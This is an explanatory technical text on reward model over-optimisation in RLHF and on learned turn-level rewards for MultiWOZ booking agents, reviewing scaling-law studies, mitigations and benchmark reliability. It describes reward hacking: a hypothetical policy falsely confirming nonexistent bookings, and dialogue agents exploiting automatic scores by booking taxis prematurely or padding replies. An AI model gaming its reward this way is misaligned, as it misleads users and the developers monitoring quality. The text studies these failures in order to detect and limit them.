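| Names a suitable guesthouse and asks how many nights | 30% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lists three suitable hotels | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Recommends a hotel in the wrong district | 19.9% | −0.5 | −0.4 |
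| Confirms a booking that doesn't exist | 0.1% | −3.0 | 2.6 |

The reward model ranks the first three kinds of reply correctly but scores the false confirmation highest. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect this error. If the test replies come from the starting policy, only about 0.3% of comparisons between different kinds of reply include a false confirmation, so the reward model gets about 99.7% of these comparisons right.

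The next table shows what happens when a developer uses this reward model for best-of-n sampling.

| Replies sampled | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.88 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 2.31 | −1.16 |

With 4 or 16 samples, the reward model nearly always ranks the replies correctly, so quality improves. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a false confirmation, in which case best-of-n returns one. The learned score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, so a developer who watched only that score would wrongly conclude that quality was still improving.

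### The founding experiment

Tracing such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

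With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting and current policies, and found that a simple curve fitted each method's scores. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives the formulas for the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
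|---|---|---|
| Gold score gained at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Gain at the peak | α<sup>2</sup> / (4β) | βe<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e<sup>α/β</sup> |

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves early on, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both take different values for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its own peak.

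The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 replies (a KL divergence of about 6), and the curve then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000 replies (a divergence of about 10). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't be right for a policy that has barely changed from its starting point, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

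The same KL divergence also reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it over-optimised more slowly as divergence increased. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. A divergence that is safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to when PPO should stop.

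### Model size and data

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β fell, so the larger models' advantage came mainly from a slower decline.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than training for one, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved the score substantially.

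In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that the result might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward.

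The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is itself a reward model. One test prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 replies, it was one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000 replies, it was one about a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model therefore scored the pothole reply above the correct answer, "A sponge". The curves measure the damage from imitating the gold model imperfectly, but not the gold model's own errors about what people prefer.

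### Newer models and methods

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with current models and focused on the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe with a clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any number of replies per prompt up to 8,192.

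This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so it can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts.

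The law comes from a simple mathematical model in which the true qualities of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the starting policy by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the chance that any given reply in the data is relevant to the current prompt. Whichever is smaller, the divergence or the data term, sets the limit. Under this bound, ten times as many comparisons can justify at most about 2.3 more units of divergence. A developer who allows more than the data can support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

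Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates the optimum under a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train a policy without a separate reward model. It finds that the reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also describes these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well. DPO is therefore still subject to over-optimization, because the policy relies on an imperfect fit to a limited set of comparisons.

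### Why noise alone doesn't explain the fall

Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among replies with a learned score of s, the average true quality is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, replies that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and replies that score 6 have an average quality of 3. Average quality rises only half as much as the score, but it still rises, so noise of this kind can't produce a curve that turns downwards.

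Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise follows some other distribution or the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves. They think the second is the main cause. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn to keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

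The proof by Aouad and colleagues includes a case in which expected quality never falls. The proxy in this case scores each reply by its expected true quality, given all the comparisons. A reply that nobody has compared gets the overall average rather than a score that happens to be high because of the fitting. Maximising this proxy within the KL limit can't reduce expected quality, so further optimisation leads to a plateau at worst. Calculating these scores requires the correct distribution of quality, which developers don't have for real replies.

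### A good fit can still give a bad policy

Besides their results on estimating rewards from rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy can fail even when the estimated reward converges on the data. Their counterexample has four possible actions, which could be four hotel recommendations. A central location is worth −1 to the user, and parking is worth 0.1.

| Hotel | True reward |
|---|---|
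| In the centre, with parking | −0.9 |
| In the centre, without parking | −1.0 |
| In the north, without parking | 0 |
| In the north, with parking | 0.1 |

Out of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the two central hotels. They give precise information about parking and none about location. The remaining comparison is between the central hotel without parking and the northern one without parking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge wrongly picks the central hotel 27% of the time. When this happens, maximum likelihood gives a central location a positive value, and a policy that picks the highest estimated reward recommends a central hotel, losing at least 1 point compared with the best choice.

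Collecting more comparisons of the two central hotels never corrects this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays at or above 0.1 for every n greater than 1, and in this example it approaches about 0.27 for large n. The estimate still converges under their measure of error, which weights each feature by how often it was tested. Location was tested only once in n comparisons, so an error in its value adds very little to the measured error.

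A pessimistic method avoids the failure in three steps:

1. Find all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons.
2. Value each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these functions gives it, relative to a fixed reference.
3. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

In the example, the reference can be the northern hotel without parking. Both central hotels do badly in the worst case because the value of a central location is very uncertain, while the northern hotel with parking loses little because the value of parking is well known. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

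This guarantee assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons cover the features of the best reply. If nobody had compared hotels with and without parking, pessimism could not have identified the right one. For more general reward functions, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that doesn't vanish with more data. Their exact method is also impractical for a neural network. They see the usual practice of keeping the policy near its starting point as a rough substitute, since the starting policy mostly writes replies like those in the data.

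Changing the ranking objective doesn't solve the problem either. The counterexample is a special case of K-wise comparison, so full maximum likelihood on rankings can fail in the same way as the pairwise loss. A longer list helps only if it includes replies that test the uncertain feature.

A policy's regret is the gap between its true reward and that of the best available policy. In the table of four replies at the start of this section, the reward model's mean squared error over the starting policy's replies is 0.05, yet a policy that always picks the highest-scoring reply falsely confirms bookings and has a regret of 5. If one in a million of the starting policy's replies were false confirmations, instead of one in a thousand, the error would be even smaller but the regret would still be 5. A low average error bounds the regret only if something also limits how much more often the trained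 policy can give rare replies than the starting policy does.

### Noisy labels

Over-optimisation doesn't require noisy labels. The 2022 gold model labelled every pair consistently, and the decline still appeared. But noise can change an experiment's outcome, as Dubois and colleagues found when they built AlpacaFarm to imitate human annotators. A single GPT-4 judge gave qualitatively different results from human feedback, especially for over-optimisation. A version with varied annotators and a quarter of the labels flipped reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human labels. Since that version changed both the annotators and the noise, this comparison alone doesn't show how much the flips contributed.

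Randomly flipped labels shrink the score gaps in the learned reward. If 90% of people prefer one reply and 25% of labels are then flipped, the recorded preference is 70%, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The better reply still scores higher if there are enough labels. But for closely matched replies, each noisy label carries only a quarter of the information of a clean one, so a developer needs about four times as many for the same precision. With fewer labels, more of the highest scores are due to luck, and optimisation selects the replies with those scores.

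Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. The peak still grew slowly with the amount of data, but the formula fitted slightly less well, explaining about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy. An experiment that uses only clean simulated labels may therefore underestimate how many comparisons a real project needs.

### Keeping the policy close to its start

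With the KL penalty from the previous section, the optimal policy gives the false confirmation 0.4% of the time at a penalty strength of 1 and 91% of the time at 0.1. A strong penalty also limits how much the policy can shift toward good replies, because it penalizes helpful and harmful changes alike.

In their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the policy settle sooner, but at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

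Çağatan and Akgün found training more stable with a KL penalty than with a bonus for varied output. In the 1-billion-parameter runs that stayed stable with the bonus, removing it gave similar results, so a low learning rate probably kept them stable. The two studies are compatible because a KL penalty can stop a policy from drifting too far without improving the quality it reaches at a given distance.

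The penalty adds little work, since developers only have to run the reference model on every reply and choose the penalty's strength. Early stopping needs no reference model, but developers have to measure quality independently at several points in training, which usually means paying for more human judgements.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose five models score the guesthouse reply between 1.6 and 1.9, and score the false confirmation 2.6, 1.1, 0.4, −1.2 and −2.0. The false confirmation averages 0.18, so the guesthouse reply scores higher. Using the lowest score instead of the average, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, lowers the false confirmation's score further. This is a practical form of pessimism that uses disagreement between the models in place of the set of plausible reward functions.

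An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If every model learned from data in which confirmations were always genuine, all five might score the false confirmation highly. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies whose titles summarise the evidence fairly well. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward). Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Averaging their weights into a single network avoids the extra computation in scoring, but it also removes the disagreement that would have shown when a score was uncertain.

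Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because judges see the replies that the policy has started to write. If a false confirmation appears in the new comparisons and people reject it, the next reward model can learn to score it lower. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The predicted gold score rises by

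βd log k,

where β is the coefficient from the reinforcement learning curve. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and so does going from four to eight, although that second step needs four extra batches of labels instead of one. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances from separate rounds add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, mentioned earlier, also improved with newer comparisons, though their story continuations hardly changed.

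Developers can also try to remove a known bias from the reward or its training data. They usually target length, but correcting for it is not enough, because the policy can exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that in the 2024 experiments with direct methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on length. Debiasing can also lower accuracy where the bias happens to favour the better response, as it did on RM-Bench's easy comparisons in *Patterning in Practice*.

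These remedies address different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. A KL penalty is the natural one to start with because it takes so little to add. If there is money for more labels, the four-reply example suggests spending it on high-scoring replies from the current policy, where an error does the most damage.

### What it looks like in training

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting errors in the reward is that the learned reward keeps rising while the replies, as judged by people, stop improving or get worse. A developer can't see this from the training reward alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Checking the replies with a second reward model that isn't used in training takes less effort, but it works only if that model doesn't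 share the first one's errors.

Small samples can hide the decline. In the riddle about holes, the gold score went up, down and up again as the number of samples grew, although the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve. If the policy's win rate against a fixed set of replies falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, it takes about 780 comparisons at each checkpoint for the drop to be twice its standard error. A developer who reads twenty replies after each run could easily miss it.

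Reading replies still helps show what has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Other warning signs are stock phrases that spread across unrelated prompts, flattery (as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025) and confident claims that nobody has checked. The developer of a booking agent can compare the learned reward with the share of bookings that the database confirms. If the reward rises and that share falls, the failed dialogues with the highest reward are the ones to read first.

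The variety of the policy's output can also change, but not always in the same direction. Çağatan and Akgün trained policies with a bonus for varied output and tracked entropy, which measures how spread out a policy's choices are. Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* instead describes policies that narrow towards repetitive patterns under sustained optimisation. A sudden change in entropy, reply length or KL divergence is therefore a reason to collect human judgements. If these confirm that reply quality has fallen, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and add the overrated replies to the next round of comparisons.

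## Rewards from ranked dialogues in booking and enquiry agents

Researchers can use a database to check whether a booking agent named a suitable hotel, so they can rank whole dialogues without human readers. They have used these rankings to compare pairwise and listwise rewards for training the agents.

### The MultiWOZ task

Most of this work uses MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of 10,438 written conversations. In each, one person played a tourist with an assigned goal, such as finding a cheap hotel with parking and booking it for two nights, and another played a clerk at an information centre. The conversations cover hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police, and many involve more than one. Researchers train on 8,438 dialogues and keep 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

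A program scores the agent on three measures:

- Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the agent's last suggestion in every domain meets the user's constraints.
- Success is the percentage of dialogues in which the agent also gives every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences the agent's replies share with the clerk's recorded replies.

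The usual summary is the Combined Score:

Combined Score = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU.

An agent with an Inform rate of 90, a Success rate of 80 and a BLEU score of 18 gets 103. One extra point of BLEU adds as much to the score as two extra points of Success, so an agent can raise its score by wording its replies more like the clerk's without helping any more users.

In the standard test, the agent replies to each user message in a recorded conversation, and the next user message is the same whatever the agent wrote.

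The simplest reward for a booking or enquiry agent is a bonus for reaching the user's goal and a penalty for failing. Agents learn slowly from this reward because an untrained agent rarely succeeds. If a booking requires five correct turns and the agent gets each one right half the time, only one dialogue in 32 earns the bonus. With ten such turns, about one in a thousand does. The bonus also doesn't show which turns led to success. Practising on real users for long enough to learn this is mostly impractical, so researchers usually train these agents offline.

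Training an agent to imitate recorded clerks avoids relying on a rare reward, but it gives every turn equal weight. Almost every conversation contains a goodbye, so the agent gets far more practice at saying goodbye than at booking a train for eight people.

### How CASPI turns dialogue scores into turn rewards

Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, introduced CASPI, which learns how much each turn contributes and then concentrates the imitation on the turns that matter. It has five steps:

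1. Split the training dialogues in ten different ways, and train a small dialogue model on each split while holding some dialogues back.
2. After every pass over the data, let each half-trained model write the clerk's side of the dialogues it hasn't seen. The early attempts are poor and the later ones better, which gives a wide range of quality.
3. Score each attempt with Inform + Success + λ · BLEU. With λ = 2, this is twice the Combined Score.
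4. Train a reward network on pairs of attempts. It gives every turn a reward between 0 and 1, and the sum of the turn rewards is the reward of the dialogue.
5. Train the final agent to imitate the recorded clerks, with the learned rewards as weights.

The fourth step uses soft labels. Suppose one attempt finds a suitable hotel and gives its phone number, while another finds the hotel but forgets the number. If both have a BLEU score of 20, their Combined Scores are 120 and 70. CASPI doesn't just label the first attempt as the winner. It sets a target of 120 / (120 + 70), or 63%, and fits the network so that

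R(τ<sub>1</sub>) / (R(τ<sub>1</sub>) + R(τ<sub>2</sub>))

comes close to it. Total rewards of 2.4 and 1.4 would fit exactly, and so would 1.2 and 0.7. Ramachandran and colleagues also tried the exponential rule, but this linear one worked better.

In one example, a user books a train. The network assigns 0.06 to the turn that asks for the day, 0.13 to the one that offers a train, 0.23 to the booking and 0.02 to the goodbye. The booking therefore counts much more than the goodbye when the final agent learns from this dialogue. The researchers chose this single example, but it shows the intended effect.

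Each dialogue is scored as a success or a failure, which makes it awkward to divide the credit between turns. If the agent forgets the phone number at the end, the good turns before that mistake get less credit. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore also tried a softer measure, the fraction of the requested details that the agent supplied.

CASPI raised the Combined Score of MinTL, an existing agent built on the pretrained language model BART, from 97.8 to 108.1 with the softer measure and to 106.8 with the original one. It also raised the score of DAMD, a lighter existing agent with no pretraining, from 83.6 to 100.7. The CASPI figures are medians of five runs. The "safe" in the paper's title refers to a second loss that limits how far the agent moves from the clerks' behaviour. The researchers applied that loss to explicit actions, which MinTL doesn't produce, so the best-scoring version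 uses weighted imitation alone.

Some agents trained on little data learned to exploit the automatic scores. One booked a taxi before it had the destination or the departure time. Others filled their replies with details the user had not requested, which avoids losing points for omissions. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute both behaviours to gaps in the scores.

They also tried adding human judgement. Two agents, each trained on 5% of the data, wrote replies for 40 dialogues, and a person scored the two versions against each other. The reward network then learned from a mixture of these judgements and the automatic scores. A new agent trained with this reward got better ratings for appropriateness and fluency, and its appropriateness was comparable to that of DAMD trained on all the data. These results are promising but not reliable, because only three people rated the agent, on 24 dialogues.

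### From two dialogues to three or five

CASPI compares two dialogues at a time. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* extends this comparison to longer lists with two losses, RewardNet (based on ListNet) and RewardMLE (based on ListMLE). In the main experiments, RewardNet uses three dialogues per list and RewardMLE uses five.

Suppose a third attempt at the hotel request recommends the wrong hotel and scores 20. RewardNet divides each score by the sum of all three, which gives target shares of 57%, 33% and 10%. It then uses the linear rule to fit the dialogues' total rewards to these shares. With two dialogues, this loss is the same as CASPI's. RewardMLE uses only the order of the scores and maximizes the probability of that order under the exponential rule.

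All the dialogues in a list have the same number of turns, so length can't affect the comparison of summed rewards. The researchers also expect tasks of equal length to be about equally hard. The dialogues in a list can have different goals, so the network may have to rank a hotel dialogue against a train dialogue. A person would find that difficult, but the metric scores every dialogue on the same scale.

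The agent's main loss, L<sub>W</sub>, is CASPI's reward-weighted imitation loss, which weights each turn by its learned reward. Training also uses MinTL's separate loss for dialogue state tracking, the task of summarising what the user has requested.

Using rewards directly as weights requires a meaningful zero, and of the linear and exponential rules, only the linear one provides it. RewardNet with the linear rule is therefore better suited in principle to weighted imitation, but RewardMLE with the exponential rule performed about as well in the experiments.

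The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so each turn is judged only by its own learned reward. Estimating later rewards would require another network, which made training less stable when they tried it. Ignoring later rewards makes the reward model's task harder, because it has to reward a useful question directly instead of relying on the booking that follows, and the dialogue scores don't show how much each turn contributed.

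### Sending the reward's gradient into the agent

Weighted imitation teaches the agent only to repeat recorded replies. To also improve the replies the agent generates, the researchers add a second term that uses the Gumbel-softmax method.

When a policy writes a reply, it picks one token at a time at random. The pick jumps from one token to another, so there is no smooth path from the reward back to the policy's parameters. Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a blend of all the tokens, in which token i has the share

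f<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>(l<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>)/λ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>(l<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>j</sub>)/λ</sup>.

Here l<sub>i</sub> is the policy's raw score for the token, ε<sub>i</sub> is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and λ is a temperature, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0, 0.5 and −0.3. An ordinary pick would choose only the first token, while the blend contains 59% of the first token, 36% of the second and 6% of the third (the shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding).

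The reward model reads the blend and returns a score. Every step is now smooth, so training can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the reward. The drawback is that no user ever receives a blend of words. The reward model learned from ordinary text, and it may score blends badly. The full loss for the agent's replies is

L = −α J<sub>GS</sub> + L<sub>W</sub>,

where J<sub>GS</sub> is the average reward of the blended replies, L<sub>W</sub> is the weighted imitation loss and α is 0.1 in the main experiments. Weighted imitation keeps the agent close to the recorded data while the other term raises the learned reward.

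The researchers compare Gumbel-softmax with the alternative, REINFORCE, on a toy problem. A policy chooses a number x from 1 to 30 and gets a reward of 0.5 + x/900. It starts with equal probabilities, which give an average reward of 0.517, while the best choice, 30, gives 0.533. With one sample per update, Gumbel-softmax found the best choice, much as training with the exact gradient did, but REINFORCE got stuck on a worse one. At the start, the gradient's variance was around 10<sup>−2</sup> for REINFORCE and around 10<sup>−6</sup> for Gumbel-softmax.

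This toy problem is unusually hard for the paper's version of REINFORCE, because all 30 rewards are close to 0.5 and that version has no baseline. Subtracting the average reward would cut the initial variance by a factor of about 3,000, to roughly 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is close to the figure for Gumbel-softmax. The problem shows why low variance matters, but it isn't evidence that Gumbel-softmax beats REINFORCE as people normally use it.

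### Results on MultiWOZ

The researchers built their agents on MinTL and trained each one five times with different random seeds. They also reran CASPI from its official code. The table gives their averages and the published figures for MinTL and for GPT-Critic, an agent trained with offline reinforcement learning and a hand-written success reward.

| Agent | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined Score |
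|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.78 |
| GPT-Critic | 90.07 | 76.63 | 17.83 | 101.13 |
| CASPI, rerun | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 | 104.78 |
| RewardNet | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardMLE | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 | 106.40 |
| RewardNet with Gumbel-softmax | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 | 106.83 |
| RewardMLE with Gumbel-softmax | 93.09 | 83.90 | 18.04 | 106.54 |

Without Gumbel-softmax, both new losses beat CASPI's Combined Score by about 1.5 points. Nearly all of RewardNet's lead comes from completing more tasks, whereas RewardMLE's Inform and Success rates are almost the same as CASPI's, and 1.27 points of its 1.62-point lead come from BLEU. The Combined Score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a developer because a user is more likely to notice a missing phone number than a phrase the clerk wouldn't have used.

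The next table adds results from MultiWOZ 2.1, which contains the same conversations with corrected annotations. Both new losses here include Gumbel-softmax.

| Combined Score | CASPI | RewardNet | RewardMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ 2.0, mean | 104.78 | 106.83 | 106.54 |
| MultiWOZ 2.0, lowest and highest seed | 103.42–105.81 | 105.01–109.04 | 105.72–107.61 |
| MultiWOZ 2.1, mean | 105.40 | 106.62 | 107.11 |
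| MultiWOZ 2.1, lowest and highest seed | 103.88–107.44 | 105.32–109.13 | 104.35–108.42 |

On MultiWOZ 2.0, both new methods beat CASPI on all five seeds, though in one case by only 0.15 points. On MultiWOZ 2.1, CASPI beat both of them on one seed and one of them on two others. RewardNet scored slightly higher than RewardMLE on 2.0 and slightly lower on 2.1, so these results don't show that either loss is better. Gumbel-softmax added only 0.56 points for RewardNet and 0.14 for RewardMLE, well within the variation between seeds.

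The ablations, which change one setting at a time, give a similar picture:

- Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score of RewardNet with Gumbel-softmax to about 107.2. All five values that the researchers tried gave at least 105.
- Replacing the exponential rule in RewardMLE with a squared one increased its score from 106.40 to 106.77. The researchers found RewardMLE less sensitive to this choice than RewardNet, and every version of it scored at least 104.

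Ten people also rated replies to 50 randomly chosen turns on a five-point scale, without knowing which system wrote each reply. The new agent got higher average ratings than CASPI and GPT-Critic for appropriateness and fluency. The raters saw one reply at a time, so the ratings don't measure whether a whole conversation went well.

The researchers also added their rewards to GALAXY, a stronger agent with dialogue-specific pretraining. The average score rose from 104.46 to 106.57 with RewardNet and 107.73 with RewardMLE, both with Gumbel-softmax. The original GALAXY's scores ranged from 100.07 to 109.47 across five seeds. The learned rewards lowered the score on its best seed, to 106.18 and 107.19, but raised it by between 1.8 and 5.4 points on the other four. The gap between the best and worst seeds also shrank by roughly half, although five seeds are too few to be sure that training became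 more stable.

### Do longer lists explain the gain?

The new reward model differs from CASPI's in more than the number of dialogues. CASPI's reward network uses LSTMs, an older kind of network without language pretraining, while the new one uses BART's encoder. The rerun of CASPI also scores abstract actions, such as "offer a booking", while the new model scores the text of the reply. Either difference could account for a point or two.

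A cleaner test is the ablation that varies the number of dialogues in each list within the new system. The researchers report that lists of more than two can beat pairs, more clearly for RewardMLE, but that the best length may depend on the quality of the scores. The GALAXY experiment doesn't test whether lists beat pairs, because it compares learned rewards with no learned reward and leaves out the pairwise version.

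RewardNet and RewardMLE also differ in list length and in the rule for turning rewards into probabilities, so the main results don't isolate the effect of using scores instead of an order. The researchers suggest that RewardMLE should be more robust when scores are inaccurate, because it uses only the ranking, but they didn't test this by adding errors to the scores.

RewardMLE is robust to errors in the scores only when the scores are far apart. If errors change three scores from 120, 70 and 20 to 110, 80 and 30, the order stays the same and RewardMLE is unaffected, while RewardNet's targets move from 57%, 33% and 10% to 50%, 36% and 14%. But if the scores are 121, 120 and 119, an error of two points can change the order and give RewardMLE the wrong ranking, while RewardNet's targets stay close to a third each. Testing this with artificial noise would have been easy, since a program supplies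 all the scores.

In the low-data experiments, the researchers trained their agents on 5%, 10% and 20% of the dialogues and compared them with MinTL and DAMD but not with CASPI, although Ramachandran and colleagues had already published CASPI results for the same percentages. The table gives the Combined Scores calculated from those results.

| Agent | 5% of data | 10% of data | 20% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
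| MinTL | 82.2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| RewardNet | 87.1 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| RewardMLE | 90.5 | 98.4 | 100.2 |
| CASPI, original Success measure | 92.9 | 100.1 | 102.4 |
| CASPI, softer Success measure | 92.9 | 91.3 | 99.1 |

The better version of CASPI scores highest at every training-set size. This doesn't prove that pairwise losses work better with little data, because the CASPI figures are medians of five runs and the others are means. Some of CASPI's published scores also seem hard to reproduce. With all the data, Ramachandran and colleagues reported 108.05, while the later rerun had a mean of 104.78 and a median of 105.03. Using the median instead of the mean therefore explains only about a quarter of a point of the three-point gap. CASPI's softer version scored lower with 10% of the data than with 5%, which suggests that results at this scale are unstable. A learned reward seems to help a great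 deal when data is scarce, but nobody seems to have shown that a listwise loss helps more than a pairwise one.

The Combined Score ranks the dialogues that train the reward model, and it also evaluates the finished agent. A high score therefore shows that the method can raise a chosen metric, but not that it has learned what users prefer, because no users ranked the dialogues. The reward model also has a narrower task here than in a chat assistant. The metric already scores the whole dialogue, so the model only has to divide that score between the turns.

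### How far to trust the benchmark

*Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original human conversations had an Inform rate of 75.7% under one widely used evaluation program and 90.0% under another, which handles trains differently. Both rates should be close to 100%, since the clerks mostly did what the tourists asked. On a cleaned version of the data, the rates were 82.4% and 98.9%.

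Wu and colleagues also examined 30 of their own agent's replies that had been marked wrong, and judged that 63% were not really mistakes. In one case, the user asked about a restaurant and the agent asked what kind of food they wanted. The program checked for a restaurant name because the human clerk had given one at that point in the recorded dialogue. The recording was fixed, so the user could never answer the agent's question.

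In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) checked how much such differences affect published results. They collected the outputs of 13 systems and scored them with the same program. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Inform, as published | Inform, rescored | Success, as published | Success, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
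| MinTL (small T5 version) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 82.3 |

UBAR, an agent based on GPT-2, scored so highly partly because its evaluation used some of the correct annotations. Other differences in scores came from apparently minor decisions. When several hotels match a search, for example, some evaluation programs pick one at random and check it against the user's goal, while others accept the dialogue if any of the hotels meets that goal. BLEU varied by up to two points depending on how researchers had replaced names and addresses with placeholders.

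These discrepancies are several times larger than the gap between CASPI and the listwise methods. Nekvinda and Dušek audited neither, but *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* builds on the code of MinTL and CASPI, so its comparison with the CASPI rerun is probably more reliable than its comparisons with scores copied from other papers.

The test set also requires little generalisation. Of its 1,000 user goals, 174 appear in the training or validation data, and it contains no new values for an agent to recognise. An agent could in theory memorise the whole database.

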